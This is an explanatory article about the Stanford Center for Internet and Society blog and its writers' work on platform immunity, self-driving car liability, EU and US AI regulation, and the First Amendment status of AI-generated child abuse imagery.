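# The Stanford Center for Internet and Society Blog on AI Liability and Regulation

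## The center, its blog and its early work on platform immunity

The Center for Internet and Society (CIS) is a technology law and policy program at Stanford Law School. Its fellows and affiliates, most of them scholars and lawyers with jobs elsewhere, write under their own names on its blog. The posts deal mainly with internet law, including government surveillance, encryption, copyright, and what platforms must do about their users' content. A few writers have also discussed artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly who should pay when an AI system harms someone and what rules its makers should follow.

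Lawrence Lessig, then a Stanford law professor, founded CIS in 2000. Stanford CIS's *About Us* page describes the center's purpose as studying how new technology and the law together promote or harm public goods such as free speech, innovation, privacy and scientific inquiry. Barbara van Schewick, a law professor and computer scientist, now directs the center. Its staff has shrunk since around 2012, when, according to a list in Silicon Valley Robotics' *Center for Internet & Society (CIS)*, it included separate directors for civil liberties, for privacy and robotics, and for a project that litigated over fair use of copyrighted work. Today the staff consists of van Schewick and an associate director, while Stanford CIS's *People* page lists sixty affiliates. CIS does not employ most of the people who can post on its blog, so readers should take a post as its author's opinion, not the center's.

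### Telling a post from a listing

The CIS website shows blog posts, press quotations and articles that affiliates published elsewhere in a single feed, but their web addresses differ. A blog post has "blog" in its address, followed by the year and month, and has a byline. Pfefferkorn (2024), *New Role at Stanford*, is typical. A press listing has "press" in its address, has no byline and usually opens with a quotation. For example, Stanford CIS's *How The EU's Proposed New 'Privacy' Rules Will Be A Tool* is another outlet's account of an affiliate's posts. Outside articles are under "publications" and also have an affiliate's byline, so a byline alone does not identify a blog post.

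The site also sorts its material by subject, with labels such as cybersecurity, electronic surveillance, intermediary liability and privacy. Robohub, a robotics news site, republishes the posts on robots and self-driving cars on its *CIS Blog* page. Two other Stanford centers, CodeX (the law school's center for computers and law) and the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), write about AI and law on their own sites. Stanford CIS already listed CodeX as a distinct body in 2009.

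### The writers

Riana Pfefferkorn came to Stanford in 2015 from the law firm Wilson Sonsini. She was CIS's associate director of surveillance and cybersecurity, then a research scholar at the Stanford Internet Observatory, and has been a policy fellow at HAI since mid-2024. She is still a CIS affiliate and, according to her Stanford HAI profile, "occasionally blogs". Her subjects include AI-generated sexual images of children and police warrants for chatbot records.

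Bryant Walker Smith, a lawyer and engineer, teaches at the University of South Carolina. He previously led Stanford's program on the legal aspects of automated driving and, according to Stanford CIS's *Bryant Walker Smith* profile, co-wrote the widely used scale of driving automation levels. On the blog, he writes about who is responsible for what a self-driving car does. Ryan Long practices technology and media law in Los Angeles. Stanford CIS's *Ryan Long* page lists his posts on copyright in AI-made art and on the European Union's AI law.

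Daphne Keller was an associate general counsel at Google until 2015, primarily responsible for its search products (Stanford CIS, *Daphne Keller*). She then directed CIS's work on intermediary liability until 2020 (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Daphne Keller*). She now directs platform regulation at Stanford Law School's Program in Law, Science & Technology (Stanford Law School, *Daphne Keller*).

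Jennifer Granick, who helped build the center, was its executive director from 2001 to 2007 and its civil liberties director from 2012 to 2017, according to Stanford CIS's *Jennifer Granick* profile. In between, she worked at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. She later became surveillance counsel at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), whose *Jennifer Stisa Granick* page now lists her as former counsel. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, was once a CIS research fellow and ran its privacy and robotics work. He and Walker Smith are affiliate scholars, and Pfefferkorn, Long, Keller and Granick are non-residential fellows.

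### Liability and Section 230

Liability is legal responsibility for a harm, which courts usually enforce by ordering someone to pay compensation. Suppose a user of a restaurant-review site falsely writes that a named chef once poisoned a customer. The chef can sue the user for defamation, but might prefer to sue the site, which probably has more money and can delete the post. Section 230, a US statute passed in 1996, blocks the suit against the site because a user supplied the statement, even if the site did nothing after the chef complained.

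Lawyers call such a service an intermediary, and its protection intermediary immunity. The immunity covers only other people's content, so the chef could sue the site if its own staff had written the accusation. Because of this limit, lawyers now disagree about whether the immunity covers text that a chatbot writes.

Other laws protect intermediaries less than Section 230 does. Keller explained in *Intermediary Liability and User Content under Europe's New Data Protection Law*, an October 2015 post, that Section 230 covers defamation, invasion of privacy and most other claims, but that American copyright claims fall under a separate statute, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). In Europe, the eCommerce Directive protects a service only until it knows of the unlawful content. Companies under such laws run "notice and takedown" systems, in which people report content and the company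 decides whether to remove it. Once a European chef sends a letter complaining about a post, the site must either delete the post or risk a court finding it unlawful.

### Keller's argument about over-removal

Much of Keller's writing for CIS in the 2010s was about how platforms decide whether to delete a post when they don't know if it is true. For example, a company may not know whether a post accusing a chef of poisoning someone is accurate. If it leaves the post up and the accusation is false, it may have to pay damages. If it deletes a true post, it loses almost nothing, but the author and everyone who might have read the post are worse off. A company that deletes whenever it is in doubt may therefore be acting rationally, and a small company with no budget for lawyers has even more reason to delete.

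Keller's main example was the "right to be forgotten". In the 2014 *Costeja* case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Google had to remove certain results from searches for the plaintiff's name. The EU was then drafting the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which would put a right of erasure into legislation. Keller thought the GDPR was "in many other respects a very good law", but she complained that its drafters had built a takedown system out of rules meant for banks, employers and medical offices.

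Her third post in the series, which Stanford's World Intermediary Liability Map also published, as WILMap's *Notice and Takedown Under the GDPR* (2015), goes through the procedure step by step:

1. A complaint arrives. The company may ask for proof of identity if it has reason to doubt who is complaining.
2. In most cases the company takes the content offline at once, before it has weighed the public interest. Keller knew of no other takedown law that gave one user such a veto over another.
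3. The company decides whether to erase the content for good, on a test of "legitimate interests" that the drafts barely defined.
4. If it erases the content, it informs the complainant and anyone to whom it had passed the material.
5. It may also have to give the complainant the name and contact details of the person who posted it.
6. It does not tell that person about the erasure. European regulators had already found no legal basis for Google to notify websites routinely.

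The risk of fines gave companies another reason to remove content. Depending on the draft, a company that wrongly kept something online could be fined up to 0.5%, 2% or 5% of its yearly worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of $1 billion, the maximum fine over a single post would be $5 million, $20 million or $50 million.

Keller inferred some of this from several inconsistent drafts, and she wrote that the rule on taking content offline first only "appear[ed]" to mean what she feared. In December 2015, in a post that also appears as WILMap's *The Final Draft of Europe's "Right to Be Forgotten" Law* (2015), she found that the final text had not changed much and still encouraged companies to delete content in response to legally groundless complaints. She then urged the regulators who would apply the law, in a Politico article titled *The new, worse 'right to be forgotten'*, to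 tell companies that they could read it in more speech-friendly ways.

Keller wanted European legislators to treat users' posts separately from the data that companies collect about their customers, and to apply ordinary procedural checks to the removal of posts. A complainant would have to identify the content and the legal ground for removing it, and a host would hear from the poster before deleting anything permanently. She did not ask Europe to adopt Section 230. Keller returned to the same problem and to similar fixes in a later law journal article, *The Right Tools*.

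She widened the argument in June 2018, when European politicians were pressing platforms to filter out extremist material. Keller (2018), in *Internet Platforms*, described two harms beyond lost speech. Hurried removal of Islamist content would harm security by affecting people who merely write in Arabic or discuss Islam, and by adding to the resentment that governments hoped to reduce. It would also harm competition, since a startup cannot hire large numbers of moderators as Facebook can. In the essay that the post introduces, Keller added that legislators and courts have left even old doctrines such as defamation unsettled, and that private companies can't be expected to do much better.

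### What the evidence supports

Keller also collected the research on wrongful removal in a long post, first published in 2015 and later expanded (Stanford CIS, 2021). The clearest results come from sting operations. In 2004 the Dutch group Bits of Freedom posted a nineteenth-century essay, long out of copyright, through ten internet providers and then sent them false copyright complaints. Seven took the essay down. Oxford researchers ran a similar test with a passage from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. The British provider removed it without question, while the American one first asked for the formal declarations that the DMCA requires, including one under penalty of perjury. The samples are tiny and the companies date from an earlier period of the internet, but the removals were clearly mistakes.

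Larger datasets are harder to interpret. Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter studied copyright removals from Google's services in 2006 and judged that 31% of the notices raised significant doubts about the claim. Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren examined requests against 9,890 web addresses on Israeli sites in 2018. Two thirds of the requests had nothing to do with copyright, and most of those came from one abusive complainant. Among the real copyright requests, at least 88% targeted clear infringement and only 5% targeted probably lawful use. The amount of lawful speech at risk seems to depend heavily on who sends the requests.

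Users do not reliably challenge mistaken takedowns. Jon Penney surveyed 1,296 people in 2019, and only 34% said they would challenge a takedown they thought was wrong. But in a 2020 French government survey, 58% of people with a blocked upload had contested the latest block, and 56% of those challenges succeeded.

Most of these studies concern copyright, and Keller acknowledged that many came from researchers with an interest in protecting speech. She also wanted data from defamation plaintiffs and others with valid complaints, and on companies that fail to remove content when the law requires it. Nearly all the studies cover companies working under notice and takedown, so they show that over-removal happens but don't measure how much of it full immunity would prevent.

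People with valid complaints have a serious answer to Keller. If the chef's accuser is anonymous, abroad or penniless, the right to sue that person is worthless, and Section 230 has removed the only defendant able to pay. Immunity shifts the burden of bad decisions about speech from speakers to the people they injure. Keller also objects to unmasking posters on an unverified complaint. That makes sense as a protection against retaliation, but it means the chef must begin a legal process before knowing whom to sue.

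She wrote in 2018 that removing content is often very much in the public interest. Her evidence makes a good case for checks on complaints but a weaker one for total immunity, because a legislature could keep notice and takedown and penalize false notices.

### A civil-liberties outlook, with exceptions

Keller's worry about lawful speech fits a wider concern for civil liberties among CIS writers. In September 2016, according to the CIS blog, Pfefferkorn and Granick petitioned the federal court for northern California to unseal surveillance records. The court followed a magistrate judge's recommendation and denied the petition, according to Stanford CIS's *Riana Pfefferkorn* page. In the spring of 2014, Stanford CIS ran posts on American spying on the Chinese company Huawei, on telephone metadata and on Turkey's new internet law. One post began, "The Internet is under threat, mostly from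 governments." When Pfefferkorn moved to HAI a decade later to study AI, she named encryption, digital privacy and civil liberties as continuing concerns.

These writers distrust government surveillance, but they do not oppose regulation. Van Schewick is best known for defending net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must not block or favor particular traffic. Stanford CIS's *Barbara van Schewick* profile credits her work with a large part in the federal rules of 2010, 2015 and 2024, and she was lead technical adviser on California's 2018 law. The blog still often covers the subject. In autumn 2026 Stanford CIS featured a piece arguing that California need not give up its broadband protections to get a $1.42 billion federal grant. The state's utilities commission signed for the money on November 2, but said it had neither the authority nor the intention to enforce some of the conditions.

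Calo has also asked for more law. In July 2024, he told a Senate committee that the country needed a comprehensive privacy statute with guidelines for businesses that build AI, according to Stanford CIS's profile *Ryan Calo*. Pfefferkorn is more cautious. In Stanford HAI's interview *Riana Pfefferkorn* (2024), she advised policymakers to ask first whether an existing law would do. Van Schewick wants more regulation and Keller warns against it, but neither wants an intermediary company deciding what users may say or see.

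Google would gain from Keller's position, and it helped to fund CIS. Stanford Law School (2006) announced a $2 million pledge from Google. In an older funding statement, the school acknowledged the company's "generous support" and said that CIS avoided litigation involving Google. In September 2014, ProPublica reported a court filing in which Stanford said Google's money was "specifically designated" not to be used for privacy work. Granick, who had drafted the filing, replied that the sentence did not match the center's policy and that no such restriction existed. Truthout's *Stanford Promises Not to Use Google Money for Privacy Research* reprints the story with her denial. After reading the filing, Grimmelmann (2014), one of the center's critics, wrote in *Stanford, Google, Privacy, Money, Ethics* that the wording was unfortunate but that he no longer believed Stanford had made such a promise.

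Jonathan Mayer, then a researcher at CIS, helped to reveal that Google was bypassing privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser, and Google paid a $22.5 million fine. According to Stanford CIS, all donors give without restrictions and van Schewick takes no corporate funding. Google last gave in 2018 and Facebook in 2019, and no donor is listed after that. Google was therefore a recent or current donor when Keller wrote her posts on Europe, in which she disclosed that she used to work for the company. Seven carmakers are also past donors. They made their last gifts between 2013 and 2015, soon after Walker Smith held a fellowship shared between CIS and Stanford's automotive research center.

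## Liability for self-driving cars and AI products

The CIS blog covered self-driving cars long before it covered chatbots. In *Publications*, Walker Smith lists 42 of his own blog posts, nearly all about automated driving. Many cover general subjects such as legislation, definitions and liability, while others respond to the conduct of a single company, such as Uber, Tesla or Waymo.

### Uber and Tesla in California

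In December 2016 Uber was testing "self-driving" cars on California roads without following the state's testing rules. Uber said the rules did not apply because they covered technology that can drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator", and it had people monitoring its cars. In Robohub's *Uber must follow California's laws* (2016), which the CIS site excerpts, Walker Smith called this reading plausible from the wording alone but untenable in context. Every car in testing needs someone watching it, and the rules themselves required a watchful test driver, so they would not have applied to any car under Uber's reading.

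California revoked the registrations of Uber's cars, and Uber trucked them to Arizona, where the governor had mocked California's "OVER-regulation". In March 2018 one of Uber's automated cars killed a woman crossing an Arizona street. Walker Smith (2018) wrote *Uber's Fatal Crash* before the facts were known. He wanted Uber to leave its data alone unless credible observers were present, and he thought that whether the woman had crossed lawfully was barely relevant to the system's performance. American drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, and automated cars had driven far less than that, so a single death was weak statistical evidence, though he did not find it reassuring. Another affiliate, Calo, pointed out in *The Courts Can Handle the Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* that a Tesla driver who died in 2016 had chosen to switch on Autopilot and had arguably accepted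 the risk, unlike the pedestrian in Arizona.

Walker Smith (2021), in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*, applied the Uber argument to Tesla's "Full Self-Driving". Tesla had told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that the feature was level two on the industry's scale, which means that it assists a human who must keep watching the road. Walker Smith agreed that this was the software's functional level, or what it could do at the time, but he distinguished that from its aspirational level, or what the developer hopes it will become. The product's name expressed Tesla's aspiration. Tesla also labeled the software "beta" and told the selected customers who tried it to pay constant attention and be ready to take over. California's statute describes test drivers in much the same terms, and it lets a manufacturer use test drivers who are not its employees. He concluded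 that Tesla was therefore testing and should follow the same rules as everyone else.

This conclusion depends heavily on the name. In 2016 Walker Smith had distinguished Tesla's Autopilot from Uber's cars, partly because Tesla did not call it self-driving and partly because its users were just trying to get somewhere. The second reason also applies to users of "Full Self-Driving", so a company might avoid the rules by choosing a more modest name. He later defended his emphasis on the term in *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving*, which documents a broad consensus, which he says includes Tesla, that "self-driving" fits only a system whose user need not pay attention.

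### Recalls, federal law and Waymo's stalled cars

In *Over-the-air updates and regulatory recalls*, Walker Smith (2024) argued that a remote software repair can be a recall, contrary to what some people have suggested. A manufacturer that finds an unreasonable safety risk must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and correct the risk, and the correction is a recall whether a mechanic makes it or the car downloads it. An update that only improves a reasonably safe car is not a recall. He proposed calling remote recalls "virtual recalls" and noted that nearly every affected car would get the fix. The label matters to companies because, as Bloomberg Law warned in 2025, failing to meet recall obligations could bring investigations and penalties.

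In *Here's Where Federal Automated Driving Law Stands* (November 2024), Walker Smith wrote that Congress had never passed a law specific to automated driving, apart from minor funding provisions, but that companies could legally deploy the cars and NHTSA could regulate them. The agency sets performance standards for new vehicles, and manufacturers certify their own compliance. It can exempt up to 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer each year from those standards, investigate crashes and pursue recalls. States license drivers and set the rules of the road.

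On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo's robotaxis stopped at dark traffic lights, some in intersections, and that the company suspended service. The next day Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggested several explanations, including that requests for remote help had exceeded what the available staff could handle. Waymo gave a similar explanation two days later. It said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals but had also sent a spike of requests for confirmation, which created a backlog. The company promised a software update, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025).

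Walker Smith thought Waymo should have planned for this. A year earlier, a federal advisory committee he vice-chaired had warned about automated cars at dark traffic signals and slow communications with remote staff. He also asked Waymo to be more forthcoming about other incidents, including two in which its cars killed pets.

All these posts rest on the idea that the company drives an automated car. Walker Smith (2026), in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record*, explains that it does so through its hardware, its software and the people who assist remotely. Because proving a system's safety directly takes millions of miles of driving, he thinks the company's trustworthiness is the best available proxy. A trustworthy company explains what it is doing and why it believes this is reasonably safe, and it admits and repairs its failures.

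It is sensible for a regulator to consider a company's trustworthiness before allowing its cars on the road. Trustworthiness is less useful to a court after a crash, because a candid company can still build a bad car. Treating the company as the driver is more useful there, because an injured cyclist could ask whether the car drove as carefully as a reasonable driver would have. That is much easier to argue about than a fault hidden in the software.

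### Long's rule and a case that tests it

Long wrote about liability as a lawyer advising AI companies and their investors. His main post on the subject, *Artificial intelligence liability*, appeared in the *LSE Business Review* in August 2021, and the CIS site lists it under March 2023. He begins with facial recognition, including a London police system with a reported error rate as high as 81%, and then asks when the maker of a malfunctioning system has to pay.

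For American law, he relies on *Jones v. W + M Automation, Inc.*, a 2006 New York Appellate Division case about a factory robot, a loading system that a German company had sold to General Motors (GM) in 1986. A fence surrounded the machine, and nobody could get through the gates while it was running. GM later put in a sliding gate without that protection. In 1995 Thomas Jones, a GM tool setter, went behind the fence, and the machine's gripper arms struck his head and pinned him. The court dismissed his claims against the companies that had made, wired and sold the system.

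Long attributes the result to the defendants' having made "only non-defective component parts", but the court said that about only two groups of defendants, Siemens and a wiring company. The German company, by contrast, had built the whole system, and it won because expert evidence showed that the system was safe until GM modified it. The difference matters to an AI company that sells a finished product, because it could not use the component argument. A later ruling on the New York State Courts site cites *Jones* in discussing a supplier whose parts were not defective and did not contribute to the accident.

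Long adds that GM could still be liable for its changes. The court did not decide that, and workers' compensation law generally stops employees from suing their employers. Safety regulators had fined GM, but a fine does not compensate the worker.

Long next discusses the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose 2020 and 2021 blog posts on AI advised companies to be transparent about automated decisions, especially those affecting a consumer's credit. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices, so a company that makes false claims about its AI could face an FTC case. Long suggests that private plaintiffs could bring such cases too, but they cannot sue under Section 5 and would need another law, such as a state consumer statute.

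For Europe, Long relies on a 2019 report on liability for AI. It recommended strict liability, under which the victim need not prove carelessness, for some uses, such as robots in public places. It also recommended holding producers liable for defects caused by later changes to a product if it was still under their control. A European Commission white paper then proposed extra duties, including record-keeping, for "high-risk" uses such as healthcare and transport. Long concludes that liability depends on whether a defect was present when the AI was released and, at least in the EU, on whether the use is high-risk.

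Suppose a carmaker sells a car with a reasonably safe automated driving system, and two years later the car hits a cyclist. Perhaps the maker had sent out an update that made the system slower to recognize bicycles at dusk, or the owner had fitted a light bar that covered the front camera.

If the owner's light bar caused the crash, Long's reading of *Jones* protects the maker, and the cyclist must seek compensation from the owner. If the update caused it, his conclusion, taken literally, would oddly protect the maker too, because the car had no defect when it was first released. He probably does not intend this, given the European passage he quotes about changes under the producer's control. Treating each update as a new release would make the maker liable.

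Walker Smith's approach, as it stands, makes the maker liable for a bad update, since the maker both changed the car and was driving it. The light bar covering the camera is a harder case. In his primer on federal law, he noted that a car does not currently become defective because it loses a mirror or its tires go bald. But he thought an automated system could count as defective if it engaged on such a car, just as a person would be unreasonable to drive it. The maker might therefore share liability with the owner if the system should have detected the covered camera and not engaged.

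His 2014 article "Proximity-Driven Liability" gives a further reason, arguing that sellers' duties could grow as they gain information about their products and control over them after sale. A carmaker whose servers show a blocked camera knows far more about its car than the German company could have known about GM's gate. He was predicting where the law might go, and *Jones* does not adopt his argument.

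The EU has since addressed software updates in its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that a defect arose after sale if the cause was an update within its control or its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and puts it back on the market becomes liable as a manufacturer. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to apply these rules, which cover products sold after that date. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, that would have made fault-based claims easier for victims to prove. Each country's own law still governs those claims.

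### Long on the EU AI Act and the American patchwork

Long's other two posts use an imaginary marketing company called Waldo. In *Patchwork AI Regulations*, Long (2023) makes it a British firm whose AI has scraped personality profiles of 100,000 Californians. He explains that California's privacy act may apply to it, and that a US court has refused copyright for a work made wholly by AI. He then supposes that a client uses Waldo's output to discriminate by age. Citing *Gonzalez v. Google*, in which the families of people killed in terrorist attacks sued over YouTube's recommendations, he says Waldo's liability depends on how far its technology enabled the wrong, but he does not decide whether Waldo is liable. The Supreme Court resolved *Gonzalez* without deciding what Section 230 covers, so the case is of little help to Waldo.

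In *Reining in AI?*, Long (2024) moves the hypothetical company Waldo to California and imagines that a customer breaches its license by passing Waldo's software to French marketers. The marketers use it to play pleasant pastry-eating sounds that subliminally encourage people to buy bread. The EU's AI Act applies to a foreign provider if its system's output is used in the EU, and it bans some subliminal manipulation. Long thinks the ban probably covers Waldo's sounds, but he leaves open whether the license terms would protect the company. He also doubts that anyone can cleanly separate AI from "traditional software", as the Act tries to do. He wrongly gives March 21, 2024 as the date the Act was adopted. GIS Reports' *The AI Act* dates the Parliament's vote to March 13 and the Council's approval to May 21.

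Kaminski and Selbst (2025) describe the core of the EU AI Act as a product-safety regime. It sets the requirements companies must meet to sell an AI system, while the Product Liability Directive covers compensation for injured people. The Act's bans took effect in February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were originally due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

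"Patchwork" has since become a slogan in American politics for the variety of state AI laws. In 2025 Congress considered pausing enforcement of those laws but dropped the idea, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *The Growing Risks of Fragmented State AI Laws*. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The International Center for Law & Economics supports a federal moratorium because firms facing duplicate and ambiguous rules spend money on compliance that could go to innovation.

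The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026) disputes the premise. Only 33 of the 276 state AI laws it examined contained rules specifically for developers or deployers, and those 33 came from 12 states. The institute still sees a place for a carefully drafted federal override. Center Forward's *Navigating a National Patchwork* (2026) reported that Congress had enacted no comprehensive AI framework as of April 2026.

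### The Senate testimony

The same dispute over state power reached automated driving in early 2026. Walker Smith testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on February 4 and posted his statement on the CIS blog. Walker Smith (2026), in *Opening Statement of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, made seven points:

1. American roads are dangerous. A South Carolinian is ten times as likely to die in a crash as someone in the UK, and robotaxis do not explain the gap.
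2. Companies that expect automated driving to cure everything will overlook its risks.
3. The companies are the drivers, and their trustworthiness is the best proxy for safety. Forcing victims into private arbitration or buying their silence betrays that trust.
4. Safety needs oversight for the decades a vehicle stays on the road, and the federal agencies responsible are tiny.
5. People will judge AI in general partly by these cars, so policy must also deal with jobs, privacy, accessibility and power.
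6. Local governments have essential expertise. Their emergency crews already wake sleeping passengers and move stuck cars, and they want to ticket companies for moving violations.
7. Congress should not override state and local authority. It should tell the federal transportation department what to do and pay for it.

Three Democratic senators sent written questions, which he answered on February 27. Amy Klobuchar asked why crash victims need access to vehicle data. He described a 2023 accident in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. Cruise showed regulators video of another car hitting her first but did not mention the dragging. He also cited a 2019 crash involving Tesla's driver assistance. Tesla said for years that it lacked key data, until an outside expert recovered it from the car. A jury's verdict included $200 million in punitive damages. The victims could sue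 only because they were not Tesla customers and so had not agreed to arbitration.

Tammy Duckworth asked about arbitration and disability. Walker Smith replied that a blind passenger who dislikes a robotaxi company's terms cannot choose to drive instead, and that bans on class actions split a pattern of discrimination into claims too small to pursue. Lisa Blunt Rochester asked about staff cuts at NHTSA and lost driving jobs. Walker Smith called the cuts to the agency's automation team devastating and said of the lost jobs, "I don't have good answers."

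His longest answer was about federal override, which lawyers call preemption. Under the current vehicle safety statute, meeting federal standards does not excuse a manufacturer from liability. The Supreme Court nevertheless blocked a suit over a missing airbag when the standard had let carmakers choose between airbags and automatic seatbelts. It later allowed a suit over a missing shoulder belt, although the standard had also offered a choice. He argued that because this seemingly simple provision took decades to interpret, a longer one would bring more lawsuits and less certainty.

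He then put twelve questions to the drafters of the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill that would limit state rules on automated cars. He asked which companies count as "manufacturers" and whether a state could still require a robotaxi company to hold the equivalent of a driving license. He also asked about a clause that preserves injury suits but refers to compliance with a provision that only the federal government can comply with.

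These drafting problems are serious, but revision could fix some of them. He does not show that a clear national rule would cost more than varied state rules. His best evidence on that point is that Waymo already operates under both California's stricter rules and Texas's looser ones.

### What happened to the bill, and who used his work

The SELF DRIVE Act was before the House in February 2026 and does not appear to have become law. Walker Smith suggested in 2024 that automated driving might get more attention in the next big transportation bill. The House version of that bill came out in May 2026, and NACo (2026), the association of American counties, values it at $580 billion over five years. In July, Ogozalek (2026, *Graves*) reported that the bill would not reach the House floor until after the August recess, with existing programs due to expire on September 30. Negotiations ran into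 further trouble over the summer (Wilson, 2026, *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*). In mid-November, campaigners were still petitioning Democrats to abandon the bill (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). Meanwhile, states have kept legislating. Chenoweth (2026, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*) described public wariness and litigation over driverless trucks.

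The industry wants steadier federal policy. Hilary Cain of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, complained in Automotive World that the transportation department had worked on automated vehicles "in fits and starts". One 2025 Senate bill would update the federal vehicle standards to speed up deployment, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *2025 Autonomous Vehicles Federal Policy Wrapped*. Walker Smith also wants more federal work on these cars, so he and the industry mostly disagree about whether states must give up power in return.

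Opponents of regulation have also used his scholarship. In April 2026 a Missouri Senate committee was considering a bill to assign liability for automated vehicles, covering both product defects and negligent operation. The Reason Foundation's *Missouri should not create special liability rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) argued that ordinary injury law could adapt. It quoted his advice, from a 2017 law review article on product liability, that would-be reformers "proceed deliberately" and ask whether their real problem is the amount of liability or uncertainty about it. The quotation is fair, since he concluded there that existing product liability law was probably compatible with automated driving. But it comes from a journal, not the CIS blog, and Reason left out his view that the company is the driver, which bears directly on negligent operation.

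Reason also cited a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Waymo co-wrote the study, but the differences are large, and figures like these reduce the need to judge safety by a company's character. The study covers too few miles for a useful comparison of deaths. At one fatality per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about a quarter of a death over that distance.

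## Platform law and AI-generated sexual images

Section 230 might block suits over what a chatbot writes, which would give its maker a defense that a carmaker lacks. The statute protects a service against claims over information from "another information content provider". It defines such a provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information.

Suppose a diner asks a chatbot about the chef from the earlier example, and it answers that the chef once poisoned a customer. If the chatbot copied the accusation from a review, the chatbot's maker can argue that it did no more than a search engine does. If no such review exists, the model composed the accusation, and it is hard to name anyone else as the author, since the diner only typed a question. The maker could reply that the model learned from other people's text, but newspaper columnists also learn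 from other people's text, and their columns are still considered their own work.

The Supreme Court has not decided whether Section 230 immunity covers AI-generated content. At the *Gonzalez v. Google* hearing in February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that it would not cover text composed by AI. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that year to remove the immunity from claims involving generative AI, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked their attempt to pass it by unanimous consent. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of a lawsuit against the maker of Character.AI over a teenager's suicide to proceed. The company had relied on the First Amendment, not Section 230.

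The CIS blog does not appear to have a post devoted to this question. Long's post on the imaginary firm Waldo mentions Section 230 in passing. In *Hey Platforms*, published on the technology site Techdirt, Pfefferkorn (2026) expected that data on the removal of intimate images might reveal tensions between Section 230 and a newer federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

Section 230 gives no protection against federal criminal law, and it specifically mentions the laws on obscenity and the sexual exploitation of children. Pfefferkorn's work on AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) therefore deals mostly with criminal law and free speech.

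### Which images the First Amendment protects

In *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, a February 2024 post on the CIS blog, Pfefferkorn wrote that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated CSAM but not faked pornographic images of teenage girls. She added that platforms would report all of it anyway, overloading a system that already received more than 30 million reports a year. The post is only a few lines long, and the argument is in the paper it announced, *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (Pfefferkorn, 2024), which the legal site Lawfare published.

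Two separate bodies of law apply. Child pornography law covers images made with real children, and the Supreme Court allowed such laws in 1982 because making and circulating the images harms those children. Obscenity law covers sexual material that appeals to prurient interest, is patently offensive and has no serious value, whoever it depicts. Most child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is also obscene, but not all of it. Pfefferkorn gives the example of a journalist's photograph of a soldier abusing a child in a war zone, which is CSAM but is not obscene because it has serious value.

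In 1996 Congress extended the definition of child pornography to images that merely "appear" to show a minor. The Supreme Court struck down that extension in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), because producing a wholly virtual image abuses nobody. The government had argued that virtual images might encourage abusers, that they share a market with real ones, and that they make it harder to prove that real images are real. The Court rejected all three arguments, the last because it would mean banning lawful speech in order to reach unlawful speech.

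Congress responded in 2003 with a ban on computer images "indistinguishable from" real ones. Pfefferkorn could see little difference from the old wording, and no court had yet ruled on the new one when she wrote. Congress also passed a separate child-obscenity statute, which applies even if the child does not exist. Under these laws and rulings, she wrote, the status of an AI-generated image depends on three questions:

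1. Did the model's training data include photographs of actual abuse? If so, the government can probably ban the image as child pornography, since making it depended on that abuse.
2. Does it show an identifiable child? If so, most federal appeals courts that have considered the question give it no protection, even if the original photograph was innocent.
3. Is it obscene? If so, the child-obscenity statute can reach it, whether or not a real child was involved.

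The First Amendment protects an image only if all three answers are no. Pfefferkorn expected few images to qualify for protection. Two appeals court decisions suggest that some non-violent depictions of older teenagers might qualify.

The least settled question is whether training a model on abuse images makes its output illegal. Pfefferkorn's colleague David Thiel found that LAION-5B, a popular data set for training image models, contained links to at least 1,000 known abuse images. If a few such images among billions were enough, prosecutors could in theory bring charges over almost anything the resulting models produce, including images with no connection to children or sex. Pfefferkorn called this a new conundrum and did not claim to solve it. She suggested a narrower law against trafficking in models that people know were trained on abuse images.

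### The Seventh Circuit finds a gap

In 2024 the Justice Department said existing federal laws clearly applied to this material, according to ABC News' *AI-generated child sexual abuse images are spreading*. When the department announced the arrest of Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco said that "CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM", according to its *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors*. ABC News also reported on what was believed to be the first federal case about purely AI-generated images.

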